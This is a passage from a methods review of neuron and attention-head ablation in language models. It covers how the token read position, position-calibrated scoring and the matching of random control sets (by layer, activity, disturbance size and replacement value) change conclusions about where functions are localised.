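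The effect of silencing attention heads can depend on the token position at which they are silenced. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave the small model Pythia-410M long strings of symbols containing either 50 or 150 copies of B, followed by a fixed cue to answer with one of two words, "various" or "successful". Neither word is correct, but the model's preference between them shifts with the number of Bs. For each of four orderings of the symbols, they selected between one and 12 attention heads whose output at the last token accounts for this shift. Zeroing those heads at the last token removed 66% to 92% of the shift. Zeroing them only at the symbols removed at most 6%, about as little as zeroing random heads at the last token. This is partly because they selected the heads for their output at the last token. Heads selected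 for their output at the symbols might have mattered there.

Li and colleagues also compared other pairs of answer words, still measuring at the last token. For each new pair, they either selected new heads or kept the ones selected for "various" and "successful".

| Words measured | Shift removed, new heads | Shift removed, original heads | Overlap of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 81% | 77% | 0.61 |
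| A / B | 86% | 70% | 0.39 |
| cat / dog | 64% | 38% | 0.24 |

The overlap is the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set. Ablating random heads removed 5% to 8%, so the original heads still matter for "cat" and "dog", but much less than for "yes" and "no". Some of the original heads probably help produce particular answer words and have little to do with counting symbols. The new sets could differ in size from the original sets, which may explain part of their advantage. In a larger check with 1,024 combinations of answer words and orderings, the original heads met Li and colleagues' thresholds for a strong effect in only 6% of cases. A result with one pair of answer words is therefore weak evidence about the ability in general, even if the measured position stays the same.

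### The last token, the key word and the average

The last token is a natural place to read neurons when the function depends on the whole prompt. But at that position the model is also predicting the next word, and traces of earlier processing may be gone. The last token can also differ between target and comparison prompts. If all the target prompts end in a full stop and half of the comparison prompts end in a noun, the ranking will pick up neurons that respond to full stops.

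Reading at the word that carries the function avoids this loss of earlier activity. For a loop in a computer program, this could be the keyword `for`, and for negation, the word "not". But the researcher has to know in advance which word to read, which is difficult for a function as diffuse as social reasoning. A neuron's activation at that word also depends only on the text up to that point. At `for`, the model has not yet processed the body of the loop, so a neuron that responds to the loop's content will look irrelevant.

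An average over tokens needs no such knowledge, but it dilutes brief responses. If a neuron responds by 2 at one token in a prompt of 20 tokens and not at all elsewhere, its average response is

$$\frac{2 + 19 \times 0}{20} = 0.1$$

Dividing by the spread restores some of this loss. Let a neuron respond by $r$ at $m$ of $T$ tokens, and let its activation fluctuate independently at each token with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average response is $rm/T$, and the standard deviation of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so the standardised response is

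$$\frac{rm/T}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{rm}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

If fluctuations are independent across tokens, averaging over a 20-token prompt divides the standardised response of a neuron that responds at only one token by about 4.5. For a neuron that responds at every token, $m = T$ and averaging multiplies the standardised response by $\sqrt{T}$. If the fluctuations affect all tokens of a prompt together, averaging does not reduce them, and the standardised response of the single-token neuron is divided by 20. The next table shows three invented neurons in prompts of 20 tokens, with independent fluctuations and $\sigma = 1$.

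| Neuron's response | Read at the key word | Read at the last token | Average | Average ÷ its spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at the key word only | **2** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 at every token | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** | **1.79** |
| 1.5 at the last token only | 0 | **1.5** | 0.075 | 0.34 |

A different neuron ranks first at each read position. Averaging over token positions favours the neuron with a weak but continuous response, which suits a continuous function such as keeping track of the language of a text. Averaging is a poor choice for a function that the model carries out at one word.

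Averages over tokens also depend on prompt length, because a response at a single token contributes less to the average in a longer prompt. The first token can cause a larger distortion, because in many models it attracts much of the attention and has unusually large activations. If a unit's activation is 100 at the first token and zero everywhere else, its average is 10 over ten tokens and 5 over twenty, so the unit will seem to respond more strongly to whichever kind of prompt is shorter.

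Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, found an extreme case of sensitivity to length. They computed the mean difference between the residual-stream vectors of pleased and annoyed messages, which is the raw contrast for all coordinates at once. To test whether this direction was reproducible, they computed it separately on two halves of the topics and compared the results. When they averaged over all tokens in Yoruba messages, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.943 at the most reproducible layer of the model AfroLlama, where 1 means identical directions. But the direction at that layer also had a similarity of 0.997 with the one that separated long messages from short ones, so it had almost nothing to do with sentiment.

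Positive and negative scores at different tokens can cancel when they are summed. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this effect in GPT-2 small on a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. They ranked connections between components by a gradient score, summing over tokens either before or after taking absolute values. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two methods, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same method to different subsets of the data.

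A sum can also overrate a component that has a small effect at many tokens. When Haklay and colleagues replaced the sum of absolute scores with the maximum over tokens, 17.5% of the top 1% of connections changed. Summing activation times gradient over tokens can produce the same two errors for neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that cancellation removed between 7% and 13% of the total absolute score in five models.

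Researchers can reduce dilution even when they read neurons at more than one token. *H-Neurons* (2025), which looks for neurons that drive false answers, averages each neuron's contribution separately over the answer tokens and over all other tokens. A classifier that receives both averages can discount neurons that are active throughout the text, but someone must still mark the answer tokens.

### Wilam's calibrated profile

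Even if a researcher reads every prompt at the key word, comparisons between neurons can be misleading. A neuron's average activation and how much it varies both depend on the token position. The neuron may barely vary at keywords and vary widely at names, or be more active near the beginning of a text than near the end. A difference of 1 between two kinds of prompt can therefore be large relative to the neuron's usual variation at one position and trivial at another.

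*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) corrects for this by expressing each neuron's response in units of that neuron's ordinary spread at the same kind of position. The experiment covers 188 elements of Python in OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 neurons. The procedure has six steps.

1. Generate target prompts that contain the element in its proper role, for example `for` at the start of a loop. Names, nesting, length and surrounding code vary at the rates found in 253,398 real Python files.
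2. Generate comparison prompts that contain the same token in another role. The word `for` may be part of a comment, a string or a name, or belong to a different construction. There are 720 prompts of each kind.
3. Record every neuron's activation $x$ at the first token of the element in each prompt.
4. Measure each neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ordinary code, separately for 20 kinds of position. These combine four classes of token (keywords, names, symbols, and line breaks or indentation) with five bands, one for each fifth of the prompt's length.
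5. Convert each activation to $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, using the values for its own kind of position.
6. Subtract the average $z$ over the comparison prompts from the average $z$ over the target prompts.

An entry of 2 means that the neuron's activation is higher by twice its ordinary spread when the token is in its proper role than when it is not. Wilam selects the highest 5% of neurons, or 7,373, and then uses a second batch of prompts with different names and surroundings to measure how much this set would change by chance.

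Suppose that all target and comparison prompts have their read position in the same kind of position. The mean $\mu$ then cancels, and the entry for a neuron becomes

$$\frac{\bar x_{\text{target}} - \bar x_{\text{comparison}}}{\sigma}$$

This resembles a standardised contrast, but the spread is measured on ordinary code instead of the contrast prompts. The choice of positions for measuring the spread can reverse the order of two neurons, even when their activations and the read position stay the same. In an invented example, the first neuron differs by 1 between the two roles of `for`, with a spread of 0.5 at keywords and 4 over all tokens. The second differs by 1.5, with a spread of 3 at keywords and 1 over all tokens, because it fluctuates at every keyword and is nearly constant elsewhere. Dividing each difference by the spread at keywords gives scores of 2 and 0.5, while dividing by the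 spread over all tokens gives 0.25 and 1.5.

### How far position changes Wilam's selected sets

Wilam repeated the selection with fewer, coarser kinds of position for the 169 elements whose key token was consistent enough to compare. The new sets shared a median of 73% to 87% of their neurons with the original ones, depending on how coarse the division was. For 78 to 167 of the 169 elements, this overlap was lower than that between sets selected from two batches of prompts with the original method, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. The class of token affected the selection more than its place in the prompt did.

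These changes also affect the ablation results. For 16 elements, Wilam zeroed the selected neurons and measured the rise in loss at tokens that the grammar determines, such as the colon after `try`. The next table gives the median rise in nats, after subtracting the average rise for random sets of the same size.

| Training data seen by the model | 20 kinds of position | One kind for all tokens |
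|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 84 billion tokens | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 2,034 billion tokens | 0.40 | 0.73 |

By the end of training, both versions exceed the random average for 14 of the 16 elements, so either would suggest that the neurons matter. But the measured effect is almost twice as large with the cruder version. Wilam attributes this to the cruder version also selecting neurons that are highly active only because of their position, and to zeroing highly active neurons doing more damage. If that is right, the ranking that causes the most damage is not necessarily the one that best isolates the function. Some of the additional loss may come from neurons that help with every keyword, which a test on other parts of the language could reveal.

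Prompt length also matters for some elements. Wilam added code before the element and checked which neurons' responses changed. Across 31 elements, the median share of neurons sensitive to length was only 2.4%, but eight statements had much higher shares, including `with` at 55%, `for` at 49% and `if` at 47%. Part of this comes from the method, because the added code usually moves the key token into a later fifth of the prompt, where the calculation uses a different mean and spread. When Wilam kept the original mean and spread, the shares fell to 40% for `with` and 31% for both `for` and `if`. These are still substantial, so many neurons do seem to respond differently to these statements when they come later in a program.

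OpenCoder's tokeniser has separate vocabulary entries for an indented `for` and a `for` at the beginning of a line, and their embeddings are no more similar than those of two random tokens. Wilam selected neurons for each version separately. The two sets overlapped by 0.49, compared with 0.05 expected by chance and about 0.84 between two batches of prompts for the same version. About half of the neurons selected for loops therefore depend on whether the loop is indented. The selection also depends on how `for` is used, since `for` in a loop and `for` in a comprehension (a compact expression that builds a list) share only about a quarter of their neurons.

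Wilam read every element only at its first token. The results show how much the selection depends on the normalisation for position, on prompt length and on the form of the token, but not the effect of reading the same neurons at the last token of the prompt or averaging them over it. The evidence also comes from one model and one programming language, with prompts of about 55 tokens, and a keyword in code is a much clearer target than most words in ordinary prose.

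### Last token or average in probing studies

Most direct comparisons of the last token with an average over tokens come from studies of probes and directions, not ablation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. Each probe was a direction in the residual stream used to score each text. Its accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

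Reading at the last token gave accuracies of 0.957 to 0.969 for truth and 0.968 to 0.983 for sentiment. Averaging over tokens lowered the accuracy for truth by 0.007 to 0.016, a significant loss in two of the three models. It raised the accuracy for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because the whole review expresses it. Taking the highest score of any token gave lower accuracy than reading at the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10. However, they had computed the direction at the last token and then applied it to the others. This loss shows that a direction computed at one position can fail at others, but the other tokens may still contain the information.

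The last token and the average differ little in accuracy, but many different directions can separate two classes almost perfectly, and a ranking of units depends on which direction is used. Said and colleagues measured how reproducible the mean-difference direction is. In English, it was significantly more reproducible at the last token than for the average in all four models. In Hausa, it was more reproducible at the last token in all four, significantly so in two. The Yoruba results were mixed. In one model, reproducibility was 0.101 at the last token and 0.317 for the average, although a classifier could predict sentiment better than chance in both cases.

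The read position can also change the layers in which a concept seems to be present. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) used probes to detect concepts that a model had been told not to mention. The signal was strong only in early layers when read at the last token, but it persisted through nearly the whole model when averaged across tokens. The average includes the tokens that name the forbidden concept, which may explain much of this difference.

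*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares a language model's representations of pictures described in text with a vision model's representations of the pictures themselves. Averaging over the tokens that the language model generates gives a clearly better match than any single token does. The last token is therefore not always the best position to read, and the choice should depend on how the function unfolds over the text.

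These studies are only suggestive about ablation. Sadeghi and Becker found that, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detects the concept is not the one that best changes the model's behaviour. By the same reasoning, the read position that gives the best probe may not give the best set of neurons to silence.

### Why one read position may not fit every layer

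In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) traced where Llama-3-8B holds the answer to an addition problem. The prompts have the form "Calculate: 347+215 = ", and the model gives the sum as a single token. Yan ran the model on two problems and copied the residual stream at one layer from the first run into the second, either at the last token only or at all other tokens. If the model then gives the first problem's sum, the copied vectors must have carried the information that determines it.

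The result changes abruptly about halfway through the model's 32 layers. Up to layer 16, copying the last token never transferred the answer, while copying the other tokens did so about 99% of the time. From layer 17 on, copying the last token always transferred it and copying the others almost never did. Silencing attention in every layer from 18 on left accuracy at 99.9% or more, so by then the last token's activations already contain the information from the prompt that the model uses to answer.

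A ranking that reads neurons only at the last token could therefore miss the early-layer neurons that process the two numbers, because that processing happens at other tokens. Averaging across tokens would include them, but in the later layers it would mix the one token that still matters with several that do not. A researcher could instead read the earlier layers at the numbers and the later ones at the last token.

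However, Yan's method detects only information that differs between the two problems. Every prompt has the same wording, so a unit that marks the prompt as an addition problem at the last token would have much the same activation in both runs, and copying it would change little. A localiser that contrasts arithmetic with other text is designed to find such units, and they could be present at the last token well before layer 16.

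Gradient scores on other tasks give broadly similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, calculated how much each neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes to the next token in ordinary web text. The neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier token more than half of the time in the earliest layer, and less often in later layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes 64% to 74% of the total score to the last token, from which the model makes its prediction. That token is the best single choice in that study, but reading only there omits the rest of the score.

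### Ranking neurons at two positions

Little of this evidence comes from silencing neurons. Wilam's ablation varies how the ranking corrects for position but keeps the read position fixed. Li and colleagues vary the silenced positions and the measured tokens, but for attention heads. A direct test would rank the same neurons for the same output at two read positions, silence each selected set at the same tokens, and compare both with random sets. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

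*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) gives reason to expect that the two sets would differ. It ranks neurons at several token positions by how well they reveal that a model is giving a false medical answer. The top 50 neurons at different positions have very few members in common, only slightly more than expected by chance. The overall pattern of activity is more consistent across positions, which suggests that different neurons carry similar information at different tokens. If so, silencing the set from one position might do little damage because the neurons from another position still carry the information. A small effect would then not show that the function is spread evenly over the model.

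The nearest published ablation is in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025), which had LLaMA3-8B spell words one letter at a time. For each of the first five letter positions, Hiraoka and Inui scored neurons with integrated gradients on 1,000 words and selected those that ranked in the top 1% for at least 75% of the words. The first letter had the most neurons unique to it, while the sets for the second and third letters overlapped more. Silencing the 100 most influential neurons for the first or second letter reduced accuracy modestly, but silencing the top 100 for the third or a later letter reduced it much more.

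Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons for later letters matter more for spelling. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the read position, because the letter the model must predict changes with it. The first letter is also easier, since a probe can often recover it from the word's embedding alone, so the model may have other ways to produce it when some neurons are silenced. Hiraoka and Inui also report no random control sets, and silencing 100 arbitrary neurons might likewise affect later letters more than earlier ones.

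A researcher could run the missing test with the code for the language-network study, which already has a setting for the read position. They would run the same ablation twice and change only that setting. Both runs should use the same random control sets, because otherwise a difference in excess damage could come from the controls.

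## What the control neurons must match

Silencing a random set of the same size as the selected set shows how much damage comes from losing that many units. If silencing the selected set does more damage, size does not explain the difference. But the selected units may sit in layers where any loss is harmful, they may be unusually active, or silencing may move them unusually far from their normal values. A control set rules out one of these explanations only if it matches the selected set on that property.

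| Property the control shares | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Number of units | Silencing any set of this size does as much damage |
| Layer | Silencing any units in these layers does |
| Type of module | Silencing any units in, say, the attention part does |
| Weight size | Silencing any units with weights this large does |
| Usual activity | Silencing any units this active does |
| Size of the disturbance | Moving any units this far from their usual values does |

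### Number, layer and type of module

Many random controls match the selected set only in the number of units, which can be badly misleading when the selected set is concentrated in a few layers. In an invented model with ten layers of 1,000 neurons each, silencing a neuron lowers accuracy by 0.2 points if it is in the first layer and by 0.02 points if it is in any other layer, and these losses are additive. A ranking selects 100 neurons, 80 of them in the first layer. Silencing them lowers accuracy by 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.02 = 16.4 points. A random set of 100 from the whole model has about ten neurons in the first layer and lowers accuracy by about 3.8 points, so the selected set seems special. But any set of 100 neurons with 80 in the first layer would lower accuracy by 16.4 points.

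The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a second ranking selects 100 neurons in the ninth layer that the function depends on, and ablating each one lowers the score by 0.05 points.

| Selected set | Loss, selected set | Loss, random over all layers | Loss, random with the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 neurons in layer 1, none special | 16.4 | 3.8 | 16.4 |
| 100 neurons in layer 9, all special | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

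Compared with random sets from the whole model, the first selected set has an excess loss of 12.6 points and the second only 1.2. With layer-matched sets, the excesses are 0 and 3. Drawing more random sets from the whole model would not help, because the number of first-layer neurons varies by about three between draws, so the loss varies by about half a point and never comes near 16.4. Choosing as many control neurons from each layer as the ranking selected there solves the problem.

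The type of module matters for a similar reason. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of control against one selected set. Their units are single rows or columns of the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward parts. They use the term keystone neurons for units that are among the most active in their matrix on each of four prompts, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a mathematics problem in Chinese. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 of them among about 1.2 million units. The next table gives the model's percentage accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH-500), mathematics in several languages (MGSM) and programming (EvalPlus).

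| Silenced units | MMLU | MATH-500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 random units | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
| 90 random units from one type of matrix (range over six types) | 70.2–71.8 | 45.0–49.8 | 76.4–79.6 | 52.6–54.8 |
| 90 units with the largest weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 64.5 | 44.3 |
| 14,272 random units | 49.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
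| 144,064 random units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It takes about 1,600 times as many random units to do the same damage. The type of matrix makes little difference in this model. It matters more in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the selected set has 1,077 units. Silencing that many random units in the attention keys lowers the MATH-500 score from 74.8 to 62.8, while silencing as many in the first feed-forward matrix does no harm. This model's key matrices are small, so 1,077 units are probably a much larger share of them than of the feed-forward matrix.

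Units with large weights are a harder comparison than random units. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct loses 75 points without its keystone neurons, 6 without a random set of the same size, and 64 without the units that have the largest weights. A random control alone would not have shown how much damage selecting units by a criterion as crude as weight size can do. Silencing random units can also lower scores substantially. In Qwen3-8B, silencing 126 of them lowers the MATH-500 score from 94.2 to 63.8.

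Guessing would earn about 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores zero has probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. Silencing the keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B reduces all four scores to zero, but the model can still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity on web text rises only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after silencing random units.

Ji and colleagues' controls do not quite support their conclusion that keystone neurons are more than an arbitrary set of highly active units. They selected these neurons for high activity, but none of the controls matches it. Ablating another 90 equally active units might have done the same damage.

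### Usual activity

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, used control neurons that matched the selected ones in activity. They studied models that accept speech as well as text, and asked them whether a person describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. They ranked feed-forward neurons by how much more often each had a positive activation for one group of speakers than for the other, using 15 recordings per group that the model had classified correctly and confidently. They then selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each group. This gave 24 selected sets across five models, with up to three kinds of input per model.

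Damage in this experiment means a shift in the model's answers. Silencing the neurons that prefer healthy speakers should make the model answer "impaired" more often, and silencing those that prefer impaired speakers should have the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues first compared each selected set with 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer. Seven of the 24 selected sets had an effect in the expected direction and well outside the spread of the random sets. In the model Kimi-Audio, silencing one of these seven changed the answer for 88% of the healthy speakers whom the model had classified correctly, compared with 16% for the average random set.

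The seven sets that passed come from the three models whose selected neurons are comparatively often in early layers. In the other two models, few of the selected neurons are in the earliest layers, and no set passed. Random control sets drawn from the whole model, without matching layers, would have left open whether the seven sets passed only because early neurons in general have more influence on the answer.

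Zhao and colleagues then applied a second, stricter control to the seven sets that had passed and one that had not. They drew 20 more control sets, matched within each layer on how often the neurons are active and on their mean activation. Six of the seven passed again. The table gives five of the eight comparisons. The effect is the change in the log-odds of "impaired", which is positive when the model moves towards that answer.

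| Model and input | Group the neurons prefer | Effect, selected set | Effect, activity-matched sets (mean ± standard deviation) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | Healthy | +1.77 | −0.16 ± 0.76 | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o, speech | Impaired | −2.51 | −0.27 ± 0.95 | Yes |
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | Healthy | +1.60 | +0.05 ± 0.60 | Yes |
| Kimi-Audio, speech | Healthy | +0.79 | +0.15 ± 0.41 | No |
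| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | Impaired | −0.83 | +1.60 ± 0.83 | No |

In four of these rows, the activity-matched sets have an average effect near zero, but individual sets often shift the answer by half a point or more in either direction. Highly active neurons can thus have a large effect on the answer even when the researcher chooses them without regard to which group they prefer. The selected sets that passed lie about two and a half standard deviations from the mean of their activity-matched controls, which is significant but a much weaker result than the comparison with ordinary random sets.

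In the last row, the selected set passed the layer-matched test and shifted the answer in the expected direction, but most of the equally active sets had larger effects in the opposite direction. The selected set still differs from these controls, but its effect is not unusually large compared with theirs. A researcher who had used only the layer-matched control would have counted the result as a success.

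Researchers also have to silence the control neurons at the same tokens as the selected neurons. When Zhao and colleagues silenced a selected set only in part of the prompt, they silenced the random sets in the same part. Silencing the selected neurons at the last token alone had little effect. If they had silenced the random sets throughout the prompt, the comparison would have reflected the difference in tokens more than the difference in neurons.

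### The size of the disturbance

Two sets of equally active neurons can still disturb the model by different amounts. If $n_u$ is a neuron's activation, $c_u$ the value that replaces it and $w_u$ its output vector, silencing a set $S$ changes what the feed-forward part adds to the residual stream by

$$\Delta = \sum_{u \in S} (c_u - n_u)\, w_u$$

The length of this vector depends on how far each activation moves and on the lengths and directions of the output vectors. Suppose each of 100 neurons contributes a change of length $\delta$. The total has a length of about $\sqrt{100}\,\delta = 10\delta$ if the changes point in unrelated directions, because they largely cancel, and $100\delta$ if they all point the same way. Matching neurons one by one therefore doesn't guarantee the same total disturbance.

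*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) matches control neurons on how far each activation moves. Across seven languages, the method selects neurons whose activations in one language overlap very little with their activations in the others. It then replaces each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other six languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raises the loss in the neurons' own language by 1.198 nats on average and the loss in the others by only 0.006.

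These neurons were selected because their averages differ between languages, so replacing one average with another shifts them a long way. To test whether the size of this shift alone explains the damage, the control shifts random neurons from outside the selected sets, with the same number in each layer. Each control neuron shifts by as many of its own standard deviations as the selected neurons do, between 1.6 and 2.2 depending on the language. The loss then rises by 0.013 in the target language, about 1% of the effect of shifting the selected neurons, and by the same amount in the other languages. The results are almost the same in SmolLM3, a smaller model, where the loss rises by 0.010 for the control and 1.395 for the selected neurons.

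This is strong evidence that the damage depends on which neurons move. However, the control matches the size of the shift in standard deviations, not in absolute distance. A shift of two standard deviations moves a neuron by 1 if its standard deviation is 0.5, but by only 0.2 if its standard deviation is 0.1. If the random neurons vary less than the selected ones, the control therefore disturbs the model less. Halving the shift lowers the control's damage from 0.013 to 0.006, so damage seems to grow roughly in proportion to distance. If so, the selected neurons' standard deviations would have to be about 90 times those of the random neurons to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

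Another difference between the two sets is harder to remove. The selected neurons receive values typical of another language, which may give the model false evidence about the language of the input, while the random neurons receive values that are merely unusual. The experiment shows that the selected neurons influence how the model processes a language, but part of the damage may come from the false evidence rather than from the loss of what the neurons normally contribute.

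Zhao and colleagues matched absolute distance in a related experiment. They shifted neurons' activations along the difference between the means for the two groups of speakers, instead of silencing the neurons. They rescaled the shifts of the random neurons so that the total length in each layer was the same as for the selected neurons. Shifting one of the Kimi-Audio sets changed 77% of the correct answers for healthy speakers, compared with 14% for the average control. Yet none of the 21 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, because random shifts of the same length often had large effects too. They therefore base their argument on ablation. Their task differs from language modelling in too many ways to say whether the stricter match explains the less favourable result.

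### Zero, mean and other replacement values

The value that replaces an activation determines how far the unit moves, so it belongs to the matching as well. If a unit's activation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on the test material, replacing it with a constant $c$ moves it by an average squared distance of

$$\overline{(a - c)^2} = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

This is smallest when $c = \mu$. Take two units with $\sigma = 1$, one with mean 10 and the other with mean 0.5. Mean ablation moves both by a typical distance of 1. Zeroing moves the first by about 10 and the second by about 1.1. If a ranking favours units with high means, zeroing the selected set disturbs the model far more than zeroing a random set, even when the two sets match in number of units, layer and module type.

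In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object that the language-network study's ranking by differences in activation is likely to pick up outlier units. Some of these units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and larger activations tend to produce larger differences. Models deteriorate badly even when these activations are only rounded, so zeroing them could produce a large loss on language tests in a model that has no language network.

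The objection is plausible but not decisive. Welch's t, the score used in that study, does not rank a unit higher merely because its activations are large. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' check with meaningless labels, described earlier, is also evidence that the ranking does not select the same outliers whatever the contrast. However, an outlier with a small but very consistent difference can still rank high. A random 1% of units contains on average only 1% of the outliers, so a few outliers in the selected set could account for much of the gap. An activity-matched control could rule this out, but the random sets in the language-network study cannot, because they match only the number of units.

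Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would help, but it might not settle the question. Ji and colleagues replaced the activations of the keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their mean over a response and, in another run, with their value at the first generated token. All four benchmark scores still dropped to zero. These neurons vary little relative to their mean, but with a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10% is still 5, which may be a large change for later layers. Either kind of ablation could do exceptional damage if the selected set includes a few such neurons.

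Zeroing can also hide an effect, most clearly for the English neurons in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. The table shows how much the loss rises in five of the seven languages when the same neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are set to zero or to their average over the other languages.

| Language | Neurons | Set to zero | Set to the average of the other languages |
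|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Spanish | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| French | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Japanese | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 |

Zeroing an English neuron changes its activation little on English text, because its mean there is typically only about half a standard deviation from zero, and is negative for 70% of these neurons. Its average in other languages is about 1.6 standard deviations from that mean. Zeroing these neurons does as little damage as shifting random neurons (0.010 for English), so a researcher who used only zero ablation would have concluded that no small set of neurons is specific to English.

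This explanation does not work as well for Spanish. The average activation of the Spanish neurons in other languages is −0.01, so zero should be almost the same replacement, yet the damage differs by a factor of eleven. An average over 616 neurons can be close to zero even when a few of them are far from zero, and those few may cause the difference.

Zero and mean ablation can disagree about whether there is an effect. A small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B measured a feature that responds to repeated words. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the residual stream down into many rarely active components. Zeroing one attention head in layer 12 cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised it by 7%. None of the heads with reported results in that layer reduced the feature under mean ablation. The two methods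 agreed on a second feature, which fell by about 30% under both when another head was ablated. This is one layer of one model, but it shows that a localisation claim can depend on the replacement value.

Hanna and colleagues prefer activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on a similar input, much as Yan did with addition problems. This avoids much of the problem with zeros because the unit really takes the inserted values. But as with Yan's method, a unit with the same activation on both inputs does not change, even if the model depends on it.

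A researcher needs to ablate the control units with the same kind of value as the selected units. Mean ablation should set each unit to its own mean, not to the single average for all units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used.

### Why the bottom of a ranking is not a neutral control

Instead of random units, a researcher can silence the lowest-ranked units as a control. These should matter least, but which units rank lowest depends on the score used. Some of the experiments on social reasoning and mathematics use this kind of control, with conflicting results.

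If the score is signed, the units at the bottom of the ranking are those most selective for the comparison prompts. In a grammar contrast, these units respond to errors, and silencing them could do as much damage as silencing the top units. The excess damage from silencing the top set would then be close to zero, although both sets serve the function. If the comparison prompts are arithmetic problems, the bottom set may instead serve arithmetic. Comparing it with the top set then tests two functions, which is useful but does not provide a baseline.

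If the score is an absolute difference, the units at the bottom of the ranking respond about equally to both kinds of prompt. Some of them may be inactive on everything, so silencing them does nothing and almost any selected set will look important by comparison. Others may be highly active on everything. The keystone neurons have high mean activations that vary relatively little, so a raw difference could easily place them near the bottom. Silencing a control set with a few dozen such units might make the model collapse, and the selected set would then seem unimportant even if the function depended on it entirely.

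Taking units from the middle of a signed ranking does not solve the problem, because these units respond almost equally to the two kinds of prompt. They are the same units that lie at the bottom of an absolute ranking.

A random set is easier to interpret because it contains each kind of unit roughly in proportion to its share of the model. Bottom-ranked units are still useful for testing the ranking itself, as in the perplexity experiments of Eswar and colleagues, but that is a different question from whether the top units are special compared with ordinary ones.

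### How far to match

Each additional match rules out an explanation but also makes the control set more like the selected set. If a researcher matches the control units to the selected units on activity for the target prompts and, separately, for the comparison prompts, both sets have the same contrast. The control units are then mostly ones that narrowly missed the cut-off. If the function depends on a somewhat larger group than the top 1%, these units probably belong to that group. Silencing them does similar damage, so the excess damage from silencing the selected set disappears. With enough matched properties, only the selected set itself would qualify as a control.

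Zhao and colleagues partly make this point. They matched control neurons on activity without regard to speaker group, but the matched neurons still carried part of the difference between the groups. They write that such sets "are not effect-free references". In their view, layer-matched random sets are the right control for testing whether influence on the answer is concentrated in a few neurons, while activity-matched sets help to identify which property of the selected neurons gives them that influence. This distinction is reasonable, although it makes the easier test the main one. The choice of main test hardly matters for the six selected sets that passed both, but it determines the result for the Qwen3-Omni set that passed only the test against layer-matched random sets.

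Researchers can limit the problem by matching only properties they can measure without the target prompts, such as layer, module type, weight size and activity on ordinary text. A unit that is always highly active would then have equally active controls, while one that becomes active only when the prompt engages the function would still differ from its controls on those prompts. It is probably better not to match the directions of the output vectors. Ablating neurons that push the residual stream in the same direction disturbs the model more than ablating unrelated ones, but this joint push may be how they carry out the function.

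## Effects at the edge of the control range

A function can look localised only because the researcher drew too few control sets. Suppose that silencing a selected set lowers a score by 4.1 points, and that silencing each of five well-matched control sets lowers it by between 1.2 and 3.9. The selected set has done more damage than every control, but a sixth control set might have lowered the score by 4.5 points. The range covers only the five sets that the researcher happened to draw, and further draws can widen that range but not narrow it.

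### How often a set beats its controls by chance

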